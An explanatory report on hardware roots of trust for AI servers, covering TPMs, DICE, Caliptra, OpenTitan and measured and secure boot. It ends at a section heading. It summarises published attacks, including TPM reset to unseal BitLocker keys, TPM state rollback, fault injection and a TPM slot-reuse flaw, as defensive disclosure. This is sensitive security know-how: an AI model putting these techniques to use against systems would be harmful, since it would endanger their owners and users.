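# Trusted Computing 3.0 and Embedded Trusted Chips: Hardware Roots of Trust for AI Infrastructure

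## What a hardware root of trust is, and why AI servers need one

A hardware root of trust is a small protected component that holds cryptographic keys, checks or records the software a computer loads, and signs statements about that software that other parties can verify. The best-known form is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most business laptops and servers. Its standard, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, comes from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body formed in 2003, and was last updated in March 2026. China has developed its own approach, Trusted Computing 3.0, in which a separate protection system starts before the main processor and can stop it.

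Computers need a root of trust because each layer of software relies on the one below it. An antivirus program relies on the operating system to show it the true contents of memory and disk, and the operating system relies on the code that loaded it. An intruder who controls a lower layer can feed false information to every layer above. Adding another checking program does not solve this, because something must check that program too. The checking therefore has to begin in a component that people assume behaves correctly. Designers put that component in hardware because hardware is harder to alter than software.

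### What "trusted" means

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) defines trust as the expectation that a device will behave in a particular way for a specific purpose. The behaviour need not be good. The group's *Trusted Platform Module Library, Part 1: Architecture* (2019) gives the example that we expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief to behave like a thief. A server that runs spyware can therefore count as trusted, provided that it accurately reports the spyware. The 2007 overview allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it does not misreport which state it was in. Someone else then decides how to respond.

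Other definitions require more. In one from the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a trusted entity performs its functions "correctly, fairly and impartially". *Trusted Computing*, part of the documentation for the Linux distribution openEuler, describes a system that follows a preset policy and blocks any modified or unrecognized program. This is a stricter aim than accurate reporting, but it also depends on whoever wrote the policy.

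The difference between expected and good behaviour matters a great deal for AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input, but cannot establish that the program reflects what its user wanted or that the data it fetched are accurate. If a model's files are the expected ones, it will pass such a check even if its training left it with a harmful flaw.

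### Hashes, signatures and the end of the regress

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A *measurement* is a hash of code or configuration that a machine records for later comparison.

A signer makes a *digital signature* by combining a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the message and that it has not changed since. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, so a verifier follows a *certificate chain* until it reaches a key it already accepts. In NVIDIA's servers, for example, each component that signs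 measurements holds a private key that no other component can read, and NVIDIA supplies a certificate chain for that key that ends at the company's own certificate authority.

*Firmware* is software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. A *hypervisor* is software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, and it normally has full access to all of them.

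NVIDIA's BlueField networking processor stores the first code it runs in read-only memory, which nobody can modify. This code reads a public key from outside the chip, hashes it, and compares the result with a value stored in fuses on the chip. If the two match, it uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of code. The regress stops at the read-only code and the fuses because nothing on the chip checks them.

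Confidence in roots of trust has to come from outside the machine. According to the 2019 architecture specification, roots must be trusted because their misbehaviour cannot be detected, and that trust can rest on certificates, evaluation by competent experts and the manufacturer's reputation. These are reasonable grounds, but not proof. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes monitors inside AI chips to detect tampering with a model's weights, acknowledges that a malicious circuit inserted during design or fabrication could bypass any monitor on the same chip.

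### Measurement, storage and reporting

The TCG divides the work of a root of trust into three roles, which different parts of the machine usually fill. The *root of trust for measurement* takes the first hash. In an ordinary computer this is the CPU as it runs the first instructions after a reset, before any other code can interfere. The *root of trust for storage*, the TPM's shielded memory, keeps the hashes where the rest of the machine cannot overwrite them. The *root of trust for reporting*, also in the TPM, signs the stored hashes so that an outsider can rely on them.

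A TPM only stores the values it receives and does not inspect the computer around it. If an attacker alters the first instructions so that they submit the hash of the genuine firmware and then run something else, the TPM will store a false record and sign it with a valid signature. The specification therefore includes the connections between the CPU, the TPM and the memory that holds the first instructions among the things that must work correctly. It also provides for a platform certificate, in which an authority such as the manufacturer vouches that a particular TPM is physically bound to a particular machine.

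### The processors in an AI server

The machine described so far has one CPU and one security chip. An AI server has many more processors, and most of them run code that is invisible to the operating system. NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, is one example.

An AI server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small processor on the server board. Administrators use it to monitor the hardware, change boot settings and install firmware over a network. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that some of these functions work while the host is switched off. NVIDIA pairs the BMC with a separate security chip, which it calls an external root of trust. It pairs further chips of this kind with the CPU's start-up firmware, the switches that connect the GPUs, and a programmable logic chip. Each root of trust measures both itself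 and the component it is paired with.

When the host powers up, the CPU runs its start-up firmware, which normally follows the UEFI standard. This firmware prepares memory and devices, then loads the operating system or hypervisor. Some CPUs, including AMD's server models, also contain a small security processor that runs its own firmware before the main cores start.

The data processing unit (DPU) is a complete computer with its own boot sequence. It handles the server's networking and storage and may have direct access to the host's memory. NVIDIA builds one into every compute tray of its Vera Rubin platform and presents its separation from the host as a protection, because security software on the DPU keeps running after an intruder has taken over the host. But the separation also makes it hard for software on the host to detect an intruder inside the DPU.

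Finally, each GPU has several controllers besides the thousands of cores that do arithmetic. The first to run is the Foundation Security Processor, which starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the CPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver on the host then sends it the location of the next firmware together with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the processor starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. A second controller, the GPU System Processor, manages the GPU's resources and negotiates encryption keys with the host. A third, SEC2, appears to produce the signed report on the GPU's state. Because the firmware is closed, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred these roles in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software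 and the hardware. They also found that a talk by NVIDIA and the company's patents assign the reporting job to different controllers.

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* also gives firmware versions for the power supplies, PCIe switches, solid-state drives, programmable logic chips, the TPM and another management controller on the GPU tray. The release notes for the machine's first firmware package, NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5*, add the DPU and two kinds of network card. Updating the CPU side of the machine one component at a time takes about 85 minutes.

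### What is at stake, and from whom

The most valuable thing on an AI server is often the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for that training. Prompts and outputs also need to be kept secret, since they may contain medical records, source code or business plans.

Very small changes to GPU memory can also compromise the integrity of a model's answers. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes work at the University of Toronto in which flipping a single bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A drop that large is easy to notice, but targeted changes may not be. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reported that in October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's answers by remotely altering its weights.

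Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and data on a network, but, as Gu and colleagues point out, a GPU has to hold code and data in readable form to compute on them. How serious this exposure is depends on who the attacker is.

*An outside intruder* starts with no rights on the machine but has several possible ways in through the layers beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used BMC firmware package and wrote nine working exploits. From the BMC they reached the host's operating system without a password, and they could turn off the signature check at start-up. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in BMCs from several manufacturers and counted about 86,000 of these controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's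 most important servers*. Researchers from Anthropic and Google later found a critical flaw in EDK II, the code base used in much of the world's UEFI firmware. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* notes that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk would not remove malicious code planted at this level, though nobody appeared to have exploited the flaw at the time.

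*The cloud operator* can ordinarily read a customer's memory without an exploit, because its administrators control the hypervisor. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, so its designers assume an adversary who controls the start-up firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the BMC, and who may even replace the GPU's firmware. The designers do not try to keep the service running, because an operator can always switch the machine off.

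*Another tenant*, a customer whose virtual machine shares the same hardware, has much less power. But researchers have found weaknesses in the partitions that divide one NVIDIA GPU among several users, and leaks through caches that the users share. Gu and colleagues observe that these attacks typically require the attacker and the victim to have direct access to the same GPU, so an operator can avoid many of them by giving each customer whole GPUs.

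Someone in the supply chain can compromise a machine before the buyer owns it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists malicious circuits in AI accelerators as a threat, since they could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or leak information. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels.

*A person with physical access* can attach instruments to the board. The 2025 survey cites an attack that extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's newer GPUs can encrypt this traffic, but the threat model for these GPUs excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside.

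### What the hardware can do

Hardware can help against these adversaries in several ways. It can identify a device, because a genuine chip holds a private key with a certificate from the manufacturer, which a counterfeit or a software imitation should not be able to produce. It can also record what the device loads, which makes a change to the firmware visible, or allow only code with a valid signature, which prevents the changed code from running.

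It can prove these facts to others. A remote customer can ask for a signed report of the machine's measurements and compare it with the values that approved code should produce before sending any weights or prompts. It can also isolate a computation by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never obtains. Isolation is needed because a certificate or signed report does not by itself stop an administrator from reading memory once the data have arrived.

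## Trusted chips: where the keys and the device identity are kept

A server can prove its identity only while its private keys stay secret. An intruder who copies one of these keys can sign reports in the server's name on any other computer, and the signatures will be valid. Trusted chips therefore keep private keys where the server's ordinary software cannot read them, and every computation that needs a key happens inside the chip. The software sends the chip a request, such as a message to sign, and gets back only the result.

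### Inside the chip

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip companies build into data-centre processors. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, hosts the project. Its public specification, *Caliptra*, describes a small computer, physically isolated from the rest of the chip, with its own processor core, read-only boot code and memory.

A random number generator uses physical noise, because anyone who could predict its output could also predict the keys made from it. Separate circuits compute hashes and signatures. The keys are stored in a protected memory called the key vault. Caliptra's firmware can select a key for the signature circuit to use but cannot read it, so a bug in the firmware should not reveal the key.

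All the keys that identify the chip derive from one secret, stored in encrypted form in the chip's fuses, which are tiny links that the factory can change once and nobody can reset. When the power comes on, the hardware decrypts the secret with a key that exists only in Caliptra's circuits, derives the first identity key from it, and immediately erases the decrypted copy. Engineers sometimes examine a faulty chip through a debug port, which could expose its secrets, so Caliptra clears the key vault and replaces the device secret with a well-known test value before the port opens.

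The specification also covers attackers with laboratory equipment. In *fault injection*, an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock at the right moment so that the processor skips a check. In a *side-channel attack*, an attacker infers a key from the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures but leaves their physical design to each chipmaker, so two products with identical Caliptra code may differ in how well they resist these attacks. The specification does not cover attackers who open the chip's package.

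A TPM contains similar parts and gives the host computer a standard set of commands for using them. China's Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) has a similar role but uses Chinese national algorithms.

### The TPM's keys

A TPM has little permanent memory, but a server may need many keys. TPM 2.0 therefore stores a few large random numbers, called *primary seeds*, and computes its root keys from them when needed. Each request for a root key includes a template that specifies the algorithm and the key's permitted uses. The same seed and template always produce the same key, so the TPM can delete a root key and recreate it later. There are three permanent seeds: one for the platform manufacturer's firmware, one for the machine's owner, and one for the device's identity.

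The *endorsement key* comes from the identity seed. The TPM's manufacturer normally signs a certificate for this key, which lets others confirm that the TPM is genuine.

The TPM derives the *storage root key* from the owner's seed and uses it to protect other keys. When a program asks for a new key, the TPM encrypts the private half under the storage root key and returns the encrypted package, which the program can save on an ordinary disk. To use the key, the program passes the package back and the TPM decrypts it internally. A disk can hold thousands of these packages, and a thief who copies them can't decrypt them without the TPM. When selling the machine, the owner can replace the seed with a single command, which makes all the old packages useless.

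The *attestation key* signs reports on the machine's state. The TPM will not use it to sign outside data that imitates one of its own reports, so a program cannot forge a report and get it signed.

The primary seeds never leave the chip. The private halves of the endorsement, storage root and attestation keys never leave it in readable form.

The endorsement key could in principle sign reports too, but it is permanent and unique, so different services could use it to track the same machine. For this reason it normally only decrypts. A *certificate authority*, an organization that issues certificates, uses it to confirm that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM:

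1. The host sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of a new attestation key.
2. The authority checks the certificate and encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key. It ties the secret to the attestation key's *name*, which is a hash of the key's public description.
3. The TPM decrypts the package, but releases the secret only if it currently holds a key with that name.
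4. The host returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

In 2026 researchers at Intel found a flaw that lets an attacker cheat at the third step, in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes to help manufacturers build TPMs. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the code does not erase a memory slot between uses. An attacker loads a key made outside the TPM, removes it, and starts a hash computation that occupies the same slot. The slot still contains the name of the outside key, so the TPM releases the secret as though it held that key. The authority then certifies a key that the attacker controls and can use to sign false reports.

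The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which are hard for an outside intruder to get but which a cloud operator already has. As of 12 August, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected and the status of most other manufacturers as unknown. It also describes a second flaw, in which variations in decryption time could let an attacker decrypt data meant for the endorsement key.

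Several manufacturers have released fixes, and certificate authorities can protect themselves from the slot flaw before every TPM is fixed. A TPM can report two names for a key, which match only if the key came from outside the TPM, so an authority can reject any key whose names match. An authority that cannot add this check can instead encrypt its secret with a new label that only repaired firmware accepts.

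### DICE: an identity for each layer of code

Many programmable components have no access to a TPM. The *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE) gives them an identity with much less hardware. It needs a secret unique to the device, a one-way function such as a hash, and a way to block access to the secret until the next reset.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the procedure. After a reset, DICE hashes the first piece of code that will run and combines this hash with the device secret. It then locks the device secret, erases any copies from memory, and starts the code, passing it only the combined value. Manufacturers may use an ordinary hash to combine the code's hash with the secret, but the specification notes that an HMAC protects the secret better. An HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, so nobody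 without the key can compute the result.

Let U be the device secret, H a hash function and A the first piece of code. The secret that A receives is

S₁ = HMAC(U, H(A))

Before A starts the next piece of code, B, it can repeat the step with its own secret in place of U:

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(B))

A key-derivation function computes each layer's secret from the previous secret and the hash of the next code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from S₂ to S₁, or from S₁ to U.

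Suppose that A is the boot loader of a network card and B is the card's main firmware. The results depend on what the card loads:

| Code that runs | Boot loader's secret | Main firmware's secret |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine A, then genuine B | S₁ | S₂ |
| Genuine A, then altered B | S₁ | Different from S₂ |
| Altered A, then genuine B | Different from S₁ | Different from S₂ |

An intruder who replaces B with malicious firmware gets a different secret. To compute the old one, the intruder would need S₁, which A should have erased before starting B. Replacing A changes both secrets, even if B is still genuine.

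Each layer can derive a pair of signing keys from its secret and issue a certificate for the next layer's public key. The certificate includes the hash of the next layer's code. If that code changes, the next layer's key changes too, and a remote party can see from the new certificate that the same card is running different code.

A legitimate security update also produces a new key, so owners have to expect new identities after updates. This can help a device recover from an attack. An attacker who exploits a bug in genuine firmware and steals its secret can impersonate the device, because the hash taken at start-up was correct. Once the manufacturer fixes the bug, the updated device derives a new secret that the attacker does not know, unless the attacker has also broken into a lower layer.

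DICE does not measure itself. Some manufacturers can update it, but the secrets it derives do not reflect the update. Customers therefore have to trust the manufacturer's update process as well as the original hardware.

Caliptra builds its keys this way and adds a step for the chip's owner. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the chip's permanent identity key at the factory. Anyone who stole the fused secret during manufacture or shipping could derive this key and impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. After delivery, the owner can program up to two random 16-byte values into spare fuses. From the next reset, the chip derives a second identity key that also depends on these values, so a thief with only the factory secret cannot compute it. CHIPS Alliance warns that the owner must register this second key in a way that resists interception, because a thief could otherwise use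 the stolen secret to register a forged key.

Caliptra then derives one key for its first firmware and another for its runtime firmware. The first firmware's key also depends on whether the chip's debugging functions are locked, so a chip open to debugging cannot present its normal identity.

### Where to put the root of trust

A root of trust can be a separate chip, a program on a processor's security core, a controller elsewhere on the board, or a block inside the processor. The choice determines which wires and memories an attacker can reach.

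Some attacks work on both firmware TPMs and separate TPM chips. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) describes TPM-FAIL, a 2020 attack that used small differences in the time TPMs took to create signatures. It worked on Intel's firmware TPM and on separate chips from STMicroelectronics, and both companies released firmware updates to fix it.

#### Discrete TPMs

A *discrete TPM* is a separate chip on the motherboard. It has its own permanent memory, and manufacturers can design the whole chip to resist tampering and have a laboratory certify it. Its main weakness is the wiring between the chip and the processor.

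Researchers have read disk encryption keys from these wires with a microcontroller that costs about $10. Software can prevent this by encrypting its exchanges with the TPM. But this encryption does not stop a different attack, which Werling and colleagues demonstrated on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop computer.

Both machines used BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, with the disk key *sealed* in the TPM. A TPM releases sealed data only under set conditions, in this case if its record of the start-up software matches a normal Windows start. The researchers started each machine from a USB drive with their own Linux system, which gave the TPM the wrong record. They then erased the record by resetting the TPM without resetting the computer. On the laptop they briefly grounded a pin, and on the desktop they interrupted the TPM's power. They then sent the TPM the hashes that a normal Windows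 start would have produced, and it released the key.

The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access and needed only jumper cables. It works because the TPM cannot check where its measurements come from. Requiring a PIN as well stops it, but an unattended server has nobody to type one. The attack does not reveal the TPM's own private keys.

#### Firmware TPMs

A *firmware TPM* is a program that runs on a security processor inside the main chip. It has no external wires for an attacker to tap, and Werling, Zahin and Seifert conclude that this makes it safer than a discrete TPM. But an attacker who compromises the security processor can also get the TPM's secrets.

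In an attack called faulTPM, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used voltage faults to take over the security processor in AMD chips, which exposed the firmware TPM's entire internal state. An attacker needed two to three hours of physical access to the machine. A PIN offered limited protection, because an attacker who has the internal state can bypass the TPM's limit on guesses.

A newer attack targeted the memory outside the processor instead of the processor itself. AMD's and Intel's firmware TPMs have no permanent memory of their own, so they save their state in the flash chip that also holds the computer's start-up firmware. The state is encrypted, and an attacker cannot read or change it, but they can save an old copy and put it back later, which also restores the old count of wrong PIN attempts.

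To detect old copies, many newer machines use flash chips with a counter that can only go up. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein et al., 2026) describes ways around this counter on both companies' processors. AMD's processor sends the flash chip a command to increase the counter but does not read the counter back to check. The researchers desoldered the flash chip from an HP laptop and put a small circuit board between it and the motherboard. The board blocked the command and sent back a false confirmation, so the counter never moved and the old copy still looked current.

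Intel's processor checks the counter, and the flash chip signs its response. On a laptop with a Winbond flash chip, the researchers used a voltage fault to extract the signing key and then forged the responses. They had to extract the key only once, because Intel's processor sets up the same key at every boot.

This removed the limit on guessing. A TPM with Microsoft's documented settings locks after 32 wrong PINs and then allows one attempt every ten minutes, so finding a four-digit PIN among the 10,000 possibilities takes up to 69 days. With the attack, it took at most 40 hours on the HP laptop. On the Intel laptop, the maximum time to find a six-digit BitLocker PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days. Two AMD desktops without the special flash chips accepted an old copy without extra steps.

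AMD could probably fix its part with a firmware update that reads the counter back, but none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. The tests covered only laptops and desktops, so they do not show how servers would fare. But they weaken the argument that moving a TPM into the processor solves the problem of exposed wires, since the TPM's state may still travel over them.

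#### External controllers and OpenTitan

Large data-centre operators also use a separate security controller on the server board, as NVIDIA does with the external roots of trust in its AI servers. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a low-power microcontroller that Google installs in servers, network equipment and other devices to identify and measure them. The control module in China's Trusted Computing 3.0 has a similar protective role.

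An external controller can check the server's firmware and restore a good copy after an attack, and an intruder who takes over the main processor still can't read the controller's keys. It protects less well against someone with physical access to the server. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat the controller's checks by attaching a circuit board to the wires that lead to the flash chip. The attacker's board could send genuine firmware to the controller and different firmware to the processor.

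OpenTitan is an open design for this kind of chip. Google and its partners publish the circuits and firmware so that anyone can inspect them, which is rare for security chips. According to OpenTitan, the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began producing the first version, a separate chip called Earl Grey, in February 2025. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* on 4 March 2026 that the chip was on sale in Chromebooks. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the design, reported in *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* that Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. A second version, Darjeeling, is built into a larger chip. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

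Even when a chip's design is open, someone has to test the finished silicon to check that it matches the published files and resists physical attack. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has tested Earl Grey, and its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the chip as part of both servers and Chromebooks. The institute has since joined the project as a testing partner, which gives it early access to new designs but makes it less independent.

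#### Caliptra and embedded roots

Caliptra puts the root of trust inside the processor, GPU, network card or drive that it protects. An attacker can no longer insert a circuit board between the root of trust and the device, and has to attack the chip itself. The root of trust also stays with the chip if someone moves the chip to another machine.

Caliptra still depends on the chip around it. In its original *passive mode*, the surrounding chip measures its own firmware and sends the hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. The specification lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat, but its table of countermeasures includes no defence against them. Version 2.0 added a *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra itself checks and authorizes the firmware that the chip loads.

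AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies develop Caliptra together, and it reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists five versions:

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release |
| 1.1 | Faster signature operations |
| 1.2 | Approval of other firmware against a signed list |
| 2.0 | Subsystem mode, firmware recovery, post-quantum signatures on firmware |
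| 2.1 | Post-quantum key exchange, management of encryption keys for storage drives |

Published designs take years to reach servers because chipmakers must first build them into products. *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) reported that version 1.0 was already in commercial data-centre chips and that several large semiconductor companies planned to use version 2.0.

Saarinen focused mainly on a weakness in Adams Bridge, the circuit that creates Caliptra's post-quantum signatures. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) had already published an attack that used measurements of the circuit's power use. That attack targeted an early version without full protection, but Saarinen found leakage in later work as well. Caliptra 2.1 has a revised circuit with countermeasures against side-channel attacks. The open design helped because outsiders could study the circuit before most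 products included it.

### Cryptography fixed in silicon

Manufacturers can update most software after a weakness is found, but not a chip's read-only boot code or its fuses, which fix the signature method and public keys the chip accepts.

If a manufacturer loses control of a signing key, a well-designed chip can recover. Caliptra's fuses hold hashes of several keys, so the manufacturer can revoke one and move to the next. Spare keys don't help if the signature method itself is broken, because every key for that method fails with it. Anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could then make the chip run malicious firmware and issue certificates for chips that do not exist. Such certificates last a long time; Caliptra's specification sets the permanent identity certificate to expire on 31 December 9999, with no way to renew it.

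Most of today's trusted chips rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. NIST has standardized several *post-quantum* replacements that should resist these attacks. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures, and ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key. The security of ML-DSA and ML-KEM depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while the security of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions.

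The TPM standard gained post-quantum algorithms in March 2026. According to Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), version 1.85 supports ML-DSA for attestation keys and ML-KEM for endorsement keys. The endorsement key needs ML-KEM because TPMs use it to receive secrets, and an attacker could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Older signature methods sign a short hash of a message, but the new ML-DSA commands process the whole message, so the standard also adds commands that accept a long message in parts.

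Products are at an earlier stage. Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), published in August, calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it meets a new set of minimum requirements for PCs, and "PQC-upgradable" if a secure update can bring it to that level. The group was still preparing its certification programme for such TPMs. The software company wolfSSL says its software TPM fully supports version 1.85. Developers can use it to prepare, but it does not add the new algorithms to TPM chips already in servers.

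Caliptra 2.0 and later versions attach two signatures to each identity certificate, one made with an elliptic-curve method and one with ML-DSA. A forger would have to break both methods to fool a verifier that requires both signatures. Using both is useful because newer methods can also be broken. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack affected no production systems, and neither Caliptra nor the TPM standard uses HAWK.

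Products with OpenTitan's post-quantum protection are already on sale. Hackster's *OpenTitan, the Open Source Hardware Root-of-Trust, is Shipping Now in Commercial Chromebooks* quotes Google as calling it the first commercially available open-source root of trust that can check its start-up code with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. Its developers plan to add lattice-based methods in the second generation.

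Replacing older cryptography became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Their statement is not evidence that any particular trusted chip is broken.

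Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but hardware may take longer. The Trusted Computing Group requires the process for upgrading a TPM to resist quantum attacks, since an attacker could otherwise forge an upgrade. If a chip's permanent boot code can check only older signatures, a software update cannot make the first step of its boot quantum-resistant, and the owner will eventually have to replace the chip.

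## Measured boot and secure boot

A trusted chip can keep its keys secret even on a server that starts malicious software. Two separate mechanisms deal with the software. *Secure boot* checks the signature on each piece of code and refuses to run code that fails the check. *Measured boot* records a hash of each piece of code and then runs it, whatever the hash is. Kunpeng's *Trusted Computing Framework*, part of the documentation for Huawei's server processors, calls measured boot "trusted boot" and links it to remote attestation, because someone outside the machine has to read and judge the record.

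Many servers use both secure boot and measured boot. A signature shows who approved a program but not whether the program is still safe, so secure boot accepts an old version with a known flaw until someone revokes it. Measured boot can be used to distinguish the old version from the new one, since their hashes differ, but it doesn't prevent either from running.

### From power-on to the initial file system

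A TPM normally has 24 *platform configuration registers*, each of which holds one value the length of a hash. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which program records what in which register on Linux. On a typical server with secure boot switched on, the sequence is as follows:

1. The CPU starts with a small block of code that ordinary software cannot change. This code hashes the main UEFI firmware and records the result in register 0. Whether anything also checks the firmware's signature depends on the manufacturer.
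2. The UEFI firmware records the hardware configuration in register 1 and any start-up code on plug-in cards in register 2. It then loads *shim*, a small first boot program, and compares it with a list of allowed certificates and hashes (db) and a list of forbidden ones (dbx). If shim passes, the firmware records its hash in register 4 and starts it. Register 7 records the secure boot settings, including both lists.
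3. Shim checks the signature on GRUB, the main boot loader, and records GRUB's hash in register 4.
4. GRUB checks the kernel's signature. It records its own commands and the kernel's command line in register 8, and every file it reads, including the kernel, in register 9.
5. The kernel unpacks the *initrd*, a small temporary file system with the tools to find and unlock the main disk. If the boot loader passes the initrd through a newer interface, the kernel hashes it into register 9.

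Microsoft's certificates are on the allowed list of most new machines. The security company ESET explains that every Linux distribution builds its own boot loader, and having Microsoft sign each one would be too slow. Microsoft instead signs shim, which rarely changes. Shim contains the distributor's own certificate, so the distributor can sign new versions of GRUB and the kernel without asking Microsoft.

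This arrangement leaves the initrd without a signature, as *Brave New Trusted Boot World* pointed out in 2022, even though the initrd handles the disk encryption key. Each machine usually builds its own initrd when it installs a new kernel, so the distributor has no finished file to sign. A *unified kernel image* solves this by packing the kernel, initrd and command line into one signed file. A small program inside the image, systemd-stub, records each part in register 11.

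These registers record only the host's start-up. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) treats a server's management controller as a separate platform. The controller must not interfere with the host's measurements, but the host does not measure it. GPUs also have their own secure boot process.

### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM combines the current value with a new measurement. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, from the project that maintains the common UEFI code base, gives the rule:

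new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose that firmware, a boot loader and a kernel have the hashes f, b and k, and that the server records all three in one register that starts at zero. The register then takes these values:

R₁ = H(0 || f)

R₂ = H(R₁ || b)

R₃ = H(R₂ || k)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces H with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement, and keep the last three digits. The firmware's hash is 412, the boot loader's is 087, and the kernel's is 655. An altered boot loader has the hash 088.

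| What the server records | First value | Second value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, kernel | 412 | 971 | 452 |
| Firmware, altered boot loader, kernel | 412 | 972 | 459 |
| Firmware, kernel | 412 | 539 | 539 |
| Firmware, kernel, boot loader | 412 | 539 | 860 |

The register should reach 452 only when the approved components are measured in the approved order. With the toy rule, an attacker who has reached 459 can calculate that adding the measurement 239 will bring the register back to 452. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, the attacker would need a measurement x for which H(459 || x) equals the expected value. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

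The attacker cannot simply clear the register either. The 2023 specification forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the whole host, and after a full reset the first code runs again and starts a new record. The attack by Werling and colleagues on a Lenovo laptop worked because physical access let them reset the TPM alone.

Each program has to measure the next one before starting it. If the altered boot loader measured itself, it could record the genuine loader's hash. Because shim measures it first, the hash 088 is already in the register when the altered loader begins to run. The loader can still falsify later measurements, for instance by recording the genuine kernel's hash and starting a different kernel. A verifier therefore cannot rely on anything recorded after the first unexpected measurement.

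The TPM is slow, so the Trusted Computing Group recommends that the CPU compute the hashes of large files and send only the results.

### The event log

A final value of 459 shows that something differed from the approved start-up, but not what. The firmware and boot programs therefore also keep an *event log* in ordinary memory. Each entry contains a register number, a hash and a description of what the hash covers.

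A verifier checks the log by replaying it, which means starting from zero, applying the extend rule to each logged hash in order, and comparing the result with the register value that the TPM has signed. In the example, the log lists 412, 088 and 655. Replaying it gives 459, which matches the signed value, so the listed hashes are the ones the TPM received. The verifier can then tell that 088 does not belong to an approved boot loader. If an intruder changes that entry to 087, the replay gives 452 and no longer matches. The log therefore needs no separate protection against alteration, although an intruder can still delete it.

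Replaying the log confirms the hashes but not the descriptions. According to the systemd project, which supplies much of the start-up software on Linux, the entry for a kernel command line contains its text, so a verifier can hash the text and compare. The entry for part of a unified kernel image contains only that part's name, so the verifier needs a *reference value*, the hash that the approved file should have.

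Linux continues to use some of the firmware's registers, so a program that runs later could add an entry that looks like it came from the firmware. To prevent this, systemd extends these registers with a fixed marker as soon as its programs can use the TPM. Any entry after the marker must have come from the operating system.

### Sealing a key to the expected software

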